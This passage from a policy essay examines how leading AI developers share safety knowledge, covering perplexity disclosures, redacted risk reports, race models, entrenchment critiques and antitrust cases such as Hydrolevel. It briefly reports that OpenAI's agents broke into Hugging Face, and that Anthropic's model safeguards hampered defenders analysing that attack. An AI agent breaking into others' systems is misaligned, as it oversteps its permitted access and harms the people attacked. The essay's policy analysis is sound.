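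The rest of the argument comes from other industries. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who asked judges, lawyers and insurers about nuclear power. Their responses suggested that thorough records of how an operator governs itself could significantly reduce its liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. Kierans and colleagues also believe that strict documentation rules for aircraft software have helped innovation by making it clearer who is liable for what.

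Nobody has measured such savings at an AI company. Regulators and insurers have decades of experience reading the records of nuclear operators and aircraft makers, but an AI developer's insurer may not yet know what to look for. A company could also save money by showing its records only to an insurer or a court, without publishing them, which would not help Cohere.

Under the reasoning in the tugboat case, if a leading developer publishes a cheap and effective safeguard, a court may decide that a five-person firm was unreasonable to do without it. Publication would then make the firm easier to sue, even though it would also make the firm's customers safer.

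### OpenAI's perplexity record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the perplexity scores of its models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. AI companies "typically treat as closely guarded trade secrets" figures of this kind, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

OpenAI gave the logarithm of each score, which is the model's average loss in predicting each fragment of text, so a lower figure is better. The scores describe models after pretraining, the long first phase of learning from a very large body of data, and before training for particular uses.

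GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct next fragment rose from 37 per cent (e⁻⁰·⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37) to 40 and then to 47. Pachocki reports that the model at 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics, even though these steps look small. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know which.

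Competitors can see from the record how far OpenAI has come and how steeply its scores improved in 2026, but not how it achieved this. OpenAI acknowledged the "competitive sensitivity" of the figures but released them because it wanted a common measure of progress on which developers could base shared limits. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate whom thezvi quotes, concludes from the release that such numbers can't be very sensitive commercially. The release doesn't establish this, because a company may give away something valuable if it expects to gain more in return, and OpenAI had just paused its own work while its rivals were free to continue.

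Outsiders can't check the scores. OpenAI measured them on its own internal code, according to Infocom, which cites TechCrunch. Releasing the test text would expose that code, and it would probably end up in other developers' training data, which would spoil it as a test. thezvi adds that OpenAI used a fairly small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into fragments. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the way OpenAI measured the scores produced the shape of the curve, though thezvi doubts it.

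Two companies' scores on the same test text are comparable only if their models split the text in the same way, as Mint's *Explained* notes. Suppose Model A splits a 1,000-character program into 250 fragments with an average loss of 0.80, and Model B splits the same program into 200 fragments with an average loss of 0.95. B's average loss is higher, but its total loss is 190 (200 × 0.95) and A's is 200 (250 × 0.80), so B predicted the program better. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text removes this distortion. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, has suggested such a measure, called bits per byte. It would still favour a model trained on more text like that in the test.

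Microsoft was able to compare its MAI-2 Base model directly with OpenAI's models because they split text in the same way and OpenAI gave Microsoft permission to report a result on the test set. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Suleyman called this access a special case. A developer without it can only guess from OpenAI's figures how its own model would have done.

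Even a perplexity score that outsiders could verify and compare would miss a great deal. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's chart although almost three years separate them, so anyone tracking only perplexity would have missed most of the company's progress in that period. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers also warn that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, either, because some text is impossible to predict.

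The record may be useful to other leading developers and to governments that want to follow progress. A smaller developer can't use it to make a product safer because it contains no safeguards, tests or accounts of failures.

### Between full publication and silence

A company with good reasons to protect some details can remove them and publish the rest. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact its Risk Reports to comply with the law, protect intellectual property, avoid harm to the public or respect people's privacy, and other reasons may count too. Intellectual property is a broad ground because it includes training methods and "other confidential business information".

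In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises to disclose where it has made each redaction and to try to give a brief reason, though it warns that many reasons will be very general. The April 2026 version had no such promise. At least 200 employees receive the complete report and can object if they think the public version hides too much.

Anthropic must send an outside reviewer a nearly complete version of any report that covers models that cross its threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that helps choose the board) can decide that the redactions are this extensive. The Trust can also request an outside review of any report, in public or in private. In a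 full review, the reviewer comments publicly on whether the redactions reasonably balance Anthropic's interests and the public's, but may not reveal confidential details such as a model's design, cost or size.

METR's 2026 review is a good argument for letting outsiders see more than the public does. METR compared Anthropic's public Risk Report from August with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Someone with only the public report could hardly have discovered this.

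Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates of its own. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi especially regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the company's progress, which a government would want to see before deciding how urgently to act. Without these details, the public has to trust METR's judgement. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access to their models.

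Everyone, including the smallest firm, can read a redacted report. But Anthropic's test for heavy redaction is whether a reader can judge the risk, so a report could pass and still omit the technical detail a smaller developer would need to copy a safeguard.

Companies can also share knowledge with selected recipients. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers tell governments about their current and planned models, including how they train them. Developers would also tell governments, independent experts and other developers about risks and safeguards, including test results, dangerous abilities, accidents and near misses. To prevent free-riding, only developers that contribute information would receive any.

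This rule of reciprocity would allow smaller companies such as Mistral to join, and a developer with an unusually good safeguard would be a valuable member whatever its size. But the scheme is only for developers of frontier models, so a firm that adapts an open-weight model would receive nothing. The private exchanges within the Frontier Model Forum have the same limit. A sharing scheme could admit more small firms if it accepted their reports of failures in adapted models as a contribution, and the original developers would probably want to read those reports.

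Companies can share more sensitive material with governments than with competitors. Kolt and colleagues say that an authority needs to keep the information secure, understand it, be able to act on it and remain independent of the companies, and they admit that governments still have to develop this combination of abilities. An authority that collected reports from several companies could publish the lessons without revealing whose model had failed or how it worked. If it doesn't publish them, smaller developers benefit only indirectly, from better-informed rules.

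Another option is to publish everything after a delay. In 2019, OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model nine months after the smallest version and watched for misuse in the meantime. Security researchers often work with fixed deadlines. Google's Project Zero normally gives a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details.

Delaying publication may harm smaller developers less than expected, because many of them use models that are well behind the most capable ones. Guidance on last year's leading models could reach them just as they start to work with similar models. This only works if the company sets the publication date in advance, since a promise to publish when it is safe may never be kept. If models are now improving twice as fast as before, the delay would have to be shorter for the guidance to be as useful.

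### What models of a race predict

Sharing could help a smaller developer and still increase the total risk if it made the race between companies closer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) presents a mathematical model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI system and only the winner's system matters.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its system then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Two further variables describe the competition:

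- *Enmity, e.* A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- *The importance of capability, μ.* Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and *μ*. If *μ* is large, skill usually decides the race, and a team gains less by cutting corners.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the follower has to choose a safety level slightly below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is at least *e*.

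With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60 per cent. If the follower learns enough from the leader to halve the lead, safety falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity is 0.25, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the probability of disaster is 20 per cent.

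Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger of a race, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, information about capabilities also increased the danger. In one example, there are two teams, and enmity (*e*) and the importance of skill relative to risk-taking (*μ*) both equal 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50 per cent. If both know both teams' capabilities, the leader is ahead by one third on average, and the average probability of disaster is 67 per cent.

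This result raises a concern about OpenAI's perplexity record, because competitors can use it to estimate how far behind they are. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, whereas OpenAI published the record partly to make an agreement possible. The result also concerns information about who is ahead, so it is not an argument against sharing a warning or a content policy.

The model leaves out the main benefit of a safety guideline, which is that it can make a given level of safety easier to achieve. Robert Trager and co-authors at GovAI examined this in their work on the trade-off between safety and performance. A developer that adopts such a guideline can keep its performance the same and run less risk. It can also use the resources it saves to build a more powerful system or release it sooner, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Total risk can therefore fall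 or rise.

For example, a new method might halve the accident risk at any given level of performance. If the developer then increases performance enough to multiply that halved risk by 1.5, the risk is still a quarter lower than before (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). If the increase more than doubles the halved risk, the risk is higher than before.

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) summarises a paper by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield on what would persuade competitors to be careful. They use "cooperation" to mean that companies take suitable precautions while still competing. A company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts its rivals to do so, if everyone gains much from safe development, if it loses little when a rival cheats, if it gains little by cheating itself, and if an accident would hurt the whole industry.

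Shared guidance mostly reduces the gain from skipping precautions. Suppose that a company values the outcome at 4 if it and its rival both take precautions, at 0 if only it does, at 5 if only the rival does, and at 1 if neither does. The company does better without precautions whatever the rival does, because 5 is more than 4 and 1 is more than 0. If published guidance reduces the burden of precautions by 2, the 4 rises to 6 and the 0 rises to 2. The company then does better with precautions in both cases, so it does not have to trust its rival. This conclusion is more hopeful than the race model's, but it assumes that the company does not use what it saves to move faster.

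### A leader and a follower

In an example with invented numbers, a leader and a follower compete to deploy a powerful new system, and only the first deployment can cause a catastrophic accident. Without sharing, the leader has a 70% chance of deploying first and a 2% accident risk if it does, while the follower has a 30% chance and a 10% risk. The total risk is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%.

| Situation | Chance that the leader is first | Leader's accident risk | Follower's accident risk | Total risk |
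|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader shares nothing | 0.7 | 2% | 10% | 4.4% |
| Its guidance makes the follower safer | 0.7 | 2% | 6% | 3.2% |
| The guidance also evens the race | 0.5 | 2% | 6% | 4.0% |
| The leader then cuts corners | 0.5 | 4% | 6% | 5.0% |

Capability spillover removes most of the benefit here, but sharing does net harm only when the leader becomes less careful in response. If the leader's accident risk stayed at 2 per cent, the total would exceed 4.4 per cent only if its chance of being first fell below 0.4. In an even race, the total exceeds 4.4 per cent once the leader's risk rises above 2.8 per cent. A fairly small loss of care by the leader can therefore outweigh a large improvement by the follower.

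The example assumes that there are only two developers, that one of them certainly deploys, that every accident is equally bad, and that the follower applies the guidance properly. It also ignores attackers. The assumption that only the first deployment counts is particularly important. If both systems reach the public and each can cause an accident independently, the chance of at least one accident is 11.8 per cent without sharing (1 − 0.98 × 0.90). Sharing guidance lowers it to 7.9 per cent, or to 9.8 per cent if the leader cuts corners, regardless of who deploys first.

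Which version fits depends on the danger. A model that helps criminals can do harm whether it is released first or tenth. But if the danger is losing control of the first system much more capable than people, the first deployment may matter far more than any later one.

Most smaller developers have almost no chance of winning the race. If a 20-person company with a homework-help app learns to filter messages better, OpenAI has no reason to hurry. Fear of a closer race is therefore mainly an argument against helping near rivals, yet schemes for sharing among selected companies tend to include those rivals and leave out the small firms. Google can read anything a company publishes for small firms, but the company can still publish content policies, tests for ordinary products and warnings, which would do little to speed Google up, and be more careful with methods that would help Google move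 faster.

Nobody has measured either developer's accident risk, how much published guidance reduces it, how much the same guidance speeds up a follower, or whether a leader responds by taking less care over safety. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace covers the company's own progress on well-specified tasks, not the effect of its publications on other developers. The effect of guidance on a follower's safety would be the easiest to study, because researchers could test smaller developers' products before and after they adopted a guideline. A leader's response would be much harder to isolate, because a company that released a model too early would seldom admit it did so because a rival was catching up.

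## Shared standards, competition law and the charge of entrenchment

A published guideline can also hurt smaller developers if it later becomes mandatory. Critics call this entrenchment, meaning that rules newcomers find harder to meet strengthen established companies. This criticism grew much stronger in September 2026, when the head of Anthropic asked for relief from competition law so that leading developers could coordinate on safety.

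### How a safety rule can hurt a smaller rival

Some safety rules cost a small company about as much as a large one. Suppose a rule requires every developer to spend $5 million a year on outside tests, records and staff. OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, so the rule would cost it about 0.025 per cent of revenue. CNBC reported in February 2026 that Cohere had ended 2025 with about $240 million in annual recurring revenue. The rule would cost Cohere about 2.1 per cent of that, more than 80 times OpenAI's share.

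The gap has probably not narrowed since. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion, which would reduce the $5 million to 0.007 per cent of its revenue. Even if Cohere's revenue had tripled in the meantime, the same sum would take a share almost 100 times as large. The 20-person company with the homework-help app could not pay at all, because $5 million would cover a $250,000 salary for every employee.

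The example treats the whole cost as fixed. If the rule instead charged a fee proportional to revenue, Cohere would pay $60,000 when OpenAI paid $5 million. A smaller developer may also gain from a rule. A bank may buy from a supplier it has never heard of if that supplier has passed a test the bank trusts, whereas OpenAI is already well known. So a higher cost relative to revenue does not prove that a rule leaves smaller companies worse off.

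The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a large company might welcome a rule that costs it money. A company that sells below cost to ruin a rival loses money at once and can only hope to recover it later. It may do better to raise the rival's costs by more than its own, because the rival then has to charge more or sell less.

For instance, a leader might answer a billion paid requests a year and a rival 50 million. A rule that costs each company $5 million would cost the leader half a cent per request and the rival ten cents. If the rival gives up and the leader can then charge one cent more without losing customers, the leader takes in an extra $10 million, or $5 million after paying for the rule. Donald Trump wondered when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy",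 according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On Salop and Scheffman's analysis, leaders may support a costly rule because they expect to profit from it.

A rule can also fit one company's methods better than another's. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that WLRN describes, developers of advanced systems would have to keep a way of shutting them down, which could include cutting off users. A company that rents out access to its model can do this in moments, but Mistral can't do it for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. That lack of control may be a good reason to have the rule. A rule about shared thresholds could favour the companies that wrote it with less justification. If they defined reliable monitoring as reading the reasoning that a model writes out, a rival with a different and equally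 good method would fail to meet the standard.

Finally, companies that help write a rule can delay their competitors. They know what it will require long before it takes effect and may already do most of it. They may also help decide who can certify compliance. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by the newsletter writer amuse, compares this to bridge inspections for which only three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months. An established company can keep selling its existing products during those nine months, but a start-up may run out of money.

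### When a guideline becomes a condition of entry

None of this happens while the guideline is voluntary. If a small firm finds OpenAI's Teen Safety Policy Pack too strict or too expensive to run, it can ignore the pack and be no worse off than before OpenAI published it.

A guideline becomes a condition of entry when someone with power over the market insists on it. A legislature may copy it into law, or a government department may buy only from companies that follow it. Insurers and cloud providers can make similar demands, and a court may follow the reasoning in the tugboat case and treat the guideline as evidence of what a careful company does. The publisher may have no part in these decisions, but it can reduce the harm by stating the purpose of each rule, so that a smaller developer can argue that it achieves that purpose in another way.

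A standard that several leading developers share is more likely to become compulsory in practice than one company's guideline. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all follow it, a large customer has little reason to accept anything less from Cohere. AI Central's newsletter article *The "Safety" Cartel* adds that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model meets it.

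### Aidan Gomez's case against rules written by dominant firms

Gomez set out this worry on 13 September 2026 in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, an essay on Cohere's website. He acknowledges the risks, saying that Cohere's systems run inside banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries, and that attacks on computer systems are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving. But he argues that a few dominant companies want to write the safety rules, decide how fast the technology progresses and have governments bend competition law for them, which is why he considers "cartel" the accurate word.

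His first comparison is with credit ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on how much capital firms must hold. It recognised three rating agencies and, Gomez writes, never published criteria for how others could qualify. The agencies earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis.

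The regulator did recognise four more agencies during those years, but mergers brought the number back to three. The comparison also fits outside evaluators better than it fits companies that publish guidelines. It has some force there because Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. An evaluator with a contract of that size has a reason to keep its client happy. METR, which accepts no payment from AI companies, does not have this particular problem.

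The other comparison is with car repair. In 1985 European carmakers obtained an exemption from competition rules for their contracts with dealers. Gomez says they had argued that cars were complex, safety-critical machines, so manufacturers needed control over who could sell and service them. European lawmakers later required carmakers to give independent garages access to technical information. The later requirement suggests a remedy as well as a danger, because a regulator can make a company share knowledge that is essential for safe work on its product instead of letting the company choose who does the work.

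Gomez's alternative is evidence-based standards that companies outside the leading group can help to write. Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, report that Gomez told an investment summit in Toronto that solutions would come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry. He also wants global coordination between countries. His proposal is more about who should decide than what the standards should contain, and industry would still supply much of the evidence. Gomez also has his own interests as a competitor. Cohere left the risk of autonomous models out of its framework, so it would have to do more if a shared standard covered that risk.

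### Other critics and the replies

The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between moral campaigners and businesses that profit from the same rule. Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026) recounts his example from the campaign for Prohibition. Baptists wanted to restrict alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted to restrict it because they sold it illegally. The Baptists made the rule respectable, and the bootleggers supplied political influence.

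The American Conservative applies Yandle's idea to the leading AI developers and suspects that open-weight models are the real target. It points out that Hugging Face used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on Anthropic's models interfered. A rule that kept such models off the market could therefore deprive defenders of a tool. The magazine also argues that a slowdown would let unprofitable companies spend less on training without fear of being overtaken by a competitor.

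In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, similarly accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control over the rules or the regulator meant to restrain it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes the charge but concludes that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive sincerely believe what they say.

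Defenders of safety rules can answer that the rules need not cover small companies. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed mandatory outside tests only for developers that train very large models and either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Cohere's revenue at the end of 2025 was less than half that revenue threshold. An exemption removes the $5 million bill, but a bank could still demand the same tests, and a growing company still has to prepare to cross the threshold.

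Some rules would also restrict the companies that write them more than they restrict competitors. If OpenAI and Anthropic trained more powerful models more slowly while Cohere and Mistral carried on, the smaller companies could catch up. The American Conservative's argument about spending therefore holds only if the slowdown also binds the challengers or they are too far behind to benefit from it. A sensible test of a proposal is whether it would stop a company that is behind from getting to where the leaders already are. A licence requirement for training any large model could do that, but a limit on going beyond the most capable existing models would not, at least for some time.

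The risks also do not depend on the motives of those who describe them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not anyone profits from saying so. Motives matter more when a company proposes a remedy, because it can be honest about a danger and still prefer the remedy that suits its own products, which is a reason to have outsiders check the proposal.

Anthropic's chief executive now agrees with part of the criticism. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes a November essay in which he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He also opposes any law that would protect companies from lawsuits merely for complying with it. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably want that provision, though a smaller developer with fewer lawyers might want it even more.

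### Whether the law makes a leader help its rivals

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) could in theory require a leading developer to share what it knows, but it rarely requires any company to help a rival.

The main American case is the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon v. Trinko*. Congress had required local telephone companies to open their networks to competitors, and Verizon had handled competitors' orders badly in New York. A law firm that bought telephone service from AT&T, one of those competitors, sued Verizon under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation. The Court ruled for Verizon. It reasoned that forced sharing can weaken the incentive to invest, that judges are badly placed to set the terms, and that talks between competitors can lead to collusion.

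The Court left a narrow exception, based on a 1985 case about ski resorts in Aspen. The owner of three mountains had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth for years, then ended the arrangement and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at the full retail price. The larger owner seemed willing to lose money to hurt the other resort. An AI developer might come close to this exception if it had a monopoly, had long sold a safety tool to a competitor at a profit, and stopped only to damage that competitor. A developer that has never shared its methods faces much less legal risk.

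European law does not generally oblige a dominant company to make its competitors better, although its language sounds more demanding. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, and in *Michelin* (1983) the Court of Justice said that a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct impair genuine competition. The case was about discounts that Michelin gave to Dutch tyre dealers, and the responsibility does not generally extend to publishing safety guidelines.

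The Court explained when a dominant company must give a rival access to something in *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, an Austrian daily newspaper with 3.6 per cent of national circulation. He wanted a much larger publisher, Mediaprint, to carry his paper in its home-delivery service for a reasonable fee. The Court set three conditions:

- The refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the company that asks for access.
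- The dominant company has no objective justification for refusing.
- The service is indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

Bronner could still distribute his newspaper by post and through shops and kiosks. The Court added that he could not prove Mediaprint's delivery service was indispensable by showing that his newspaper was too small to afford its own. He would have had to show that a second service would not be viable even for a newspaper with a circulation like Mediaprint's.

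This reasoning works against a smaller developer that wants a leading one's safety methods. The smaller developer could not succeed just by showing that it is too small to develop its own, and it can usually sell its product without the leader's methods. It would also have to prove that the leader is dominant, which is difficult while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another.

Access was easier to win in some later cases. In 2007, an EU court upheld an order for Microsoft to disclose technical information that competitors needed to make their server software work properly with Windows. In a 2025 judgment on Google's Android Auto, the Court of Justice dropped the requirement that access be indispensable for a platform that a dominant company had developed for others to use. A safety method resembles these cases only in unusual circumstances, such as when a law requires a test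 that one dominant company controls. The European Commission adopted new guidance in the third quarter of 2026 on unlawful exclusion of rivals by dominant companies, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), but guidance cannot overrule the Court.

### What competitors may agree on

The law is much stricter about agreements between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering any benefits. They judge most others by the rule of reason, examining how an agreement affects competition and whether the companies needed it to achieve a legitimate goal.

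Competition law does not exempt an agreement between competitors just because its purpose is safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable, and Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Leading AI developers would face the same difficulty if they defended a joint slowdown by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous. They could more easily defend a shared test that helps customers compare products, since such a test improves competition.

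Companies used to have more official help in judging such plans. In 2000, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, published guidelines on collaborations among competitors. These included a "safety zone" for most collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 per cent of the affected market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, said the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark", as AI Central reports.

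The two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and took comments until May, but had issued no guidelines by the summer. In November, most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for AI, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

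A new antitrust safety zone for joint research might help smaller developers more than leading ones. The International Center for Law and Economics has proposed limiting the zone to collaborators that together hold no more than 25 per cent of the market. Cohere and Mistral could probably develop a shared test within that limit, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would almost certainly exceed it. A collaboration outside the zone could still be legal, but the companies would have to defend it on its merits.

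Another model is the two agencies' 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement covers technical details, such as the signs of an attack and ways to stop it, but not prices, costs or business plans. Much of what AI developers learn from accidents is similarly technical. Discussions of release dates, training budgets or the pace of development are closer to what antitrust law forbids.

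| What companies do | Likely position under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| One company publishes a guideline on its own | No agreement, so Section 1 does not apply |
| Several exchange warnings about attacks or escaped agents | Low risk if they leave out prices, plans and release dates |
| Several write a standard that others can adopt | Depends on its effects, who controlled it and whether rivals had a fair hearing |
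| Several agree to hold back more capable models | High risk, because they restrict what they offer customers |

### Amodei's request for relief

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026). He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination between developers in democratic countries, and eventually agreements that include China. The American Conservative quotes his request for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain kinds of safety conversations.

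Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of such requests. In his view, AI companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption are "moat-digging", or building barriers against challengers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Two former enforcers, Lina Khan of the FTC and Jonathan Kanter of the Department of Justice, also saw no need for an exemption. Kanter's reason, according to Mondaq, was that the law already allows legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

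Even OpenAI did not think a waiver was necessary. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, said that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks without one, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Those talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a joint slowdown, so Lehane and Amodei could both be right. Existing law allows competitors to exchange warnings, but they would run a serious legal risk if they agreed on a pace of development. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, a much larger request than permission to hold certain conversations.

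Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrower exemption, for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, Bloomberg reported in mid-September, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. It would take effect only if Congress passed that bill with the exemption still in it.

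Such a law could leave Cohere further behind if only the largest developers are allowed to take part. Congress could prevent this by requiring those developers to admit any other developer that keeps the information secure.

Without an exemption, companies would still face some legal risk even if the government approved their plan. The Department of Justice can tell companies in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a plan, but private parties can still sue and, if they win, receive three times their damages. On 18 September, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. According to OpEdNews' *Big AI*, they allege that the companies colluded to slow down the development of AI. The plaintiffs will need more evidence than the four chief executives' public statements that AI should develop more slowly, because sharing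 that view does not necessarily mean the executives made an agreement with one another.

### The Hydrolevel case

An exemption could also weaken a small company's remedy when a competitor abuses a safety standard. The best-known case of such abuse is *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1982.

The society had more than 90,000 members and published hundreds of codes, mostly written by volunteers from industry and government. Its boiler code began as voluntary, but 46 American states and all but one Canadian province had adopted it. One paragraph of the code required a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water fell too low, because a boiler without enough water can explode.

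McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a small newcomer, sold a version with a short time delay. In early 1971, it won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important customer that had bought from McDonnell & Miller for years.

John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the society's subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and colleagues from his company met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer. They decided to ask the society whether a device with a time delay met the code. James and Hardin helped word the question to get the answer they wanted, and another McDonnell & Miller vice-president sent it under his own name.

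The society's staff passed the letter to the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, in the usual way, so he answered a question he had helped to write. He treated his reply as an unofficial communication, so he did not have to consult the rest of the subcommittee, and he warned in it that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. A member of the society's staff signed the reply and sent it on the society's letterhead. McDonnell & Miller then told its sales staff to inform customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code.

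Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and complained. In 1972, the society replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but added a warning about their use. James, who had become the subcommittee's chairman, helped draft a key part of that reply. Customers remained wary of the device.

Hydrolevel sued in 1975. McDonnell & Miller's successor and Hardin's employer settled for a total of $800,000, but the society went to trial. The jury put Hydrolevel's loss at $3.3 million. After subtracting the settlements and tripling the rest, the trial court ordered the society to pay $7.5 million. An appeals court agreed that the society was liable but found the damages excessive and ordered a new trial on the amount.

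The society argued that it had not approved the scheme or gained anything from it. The Supreme Court still held it liable, by six votes to three, because James and Hardin had acted with the authority the society appeared to give them. The majority said that a standards organisation can be "rife with opportunities for anticompetitive activity", and reasoned that liability would encourage the society to prevent abuse.

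The rule used to keep Hydrolevel out was sensible. It required a cut-off, and a delay could conceivably have been dangerous. The abuse was that a competitor's executive secretly helped to interpret the rule. An AI standards body could face the same problem if an OpenAI employee had to decide whether Cohere's way of monitoring a model was good enough. The body would need to disclose who drafted the decision, exclude the applicant's competitors from making it and let the applicant appeal to someone independent.

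Competitors can also abuse an open vote. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring feared that a widely adopted American fire-safety code would approve plastic pipes. They recruited 230 people to join the association that publishes the code and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat this campaign as protected political lobbying, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law.

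### Publishing without an agreement

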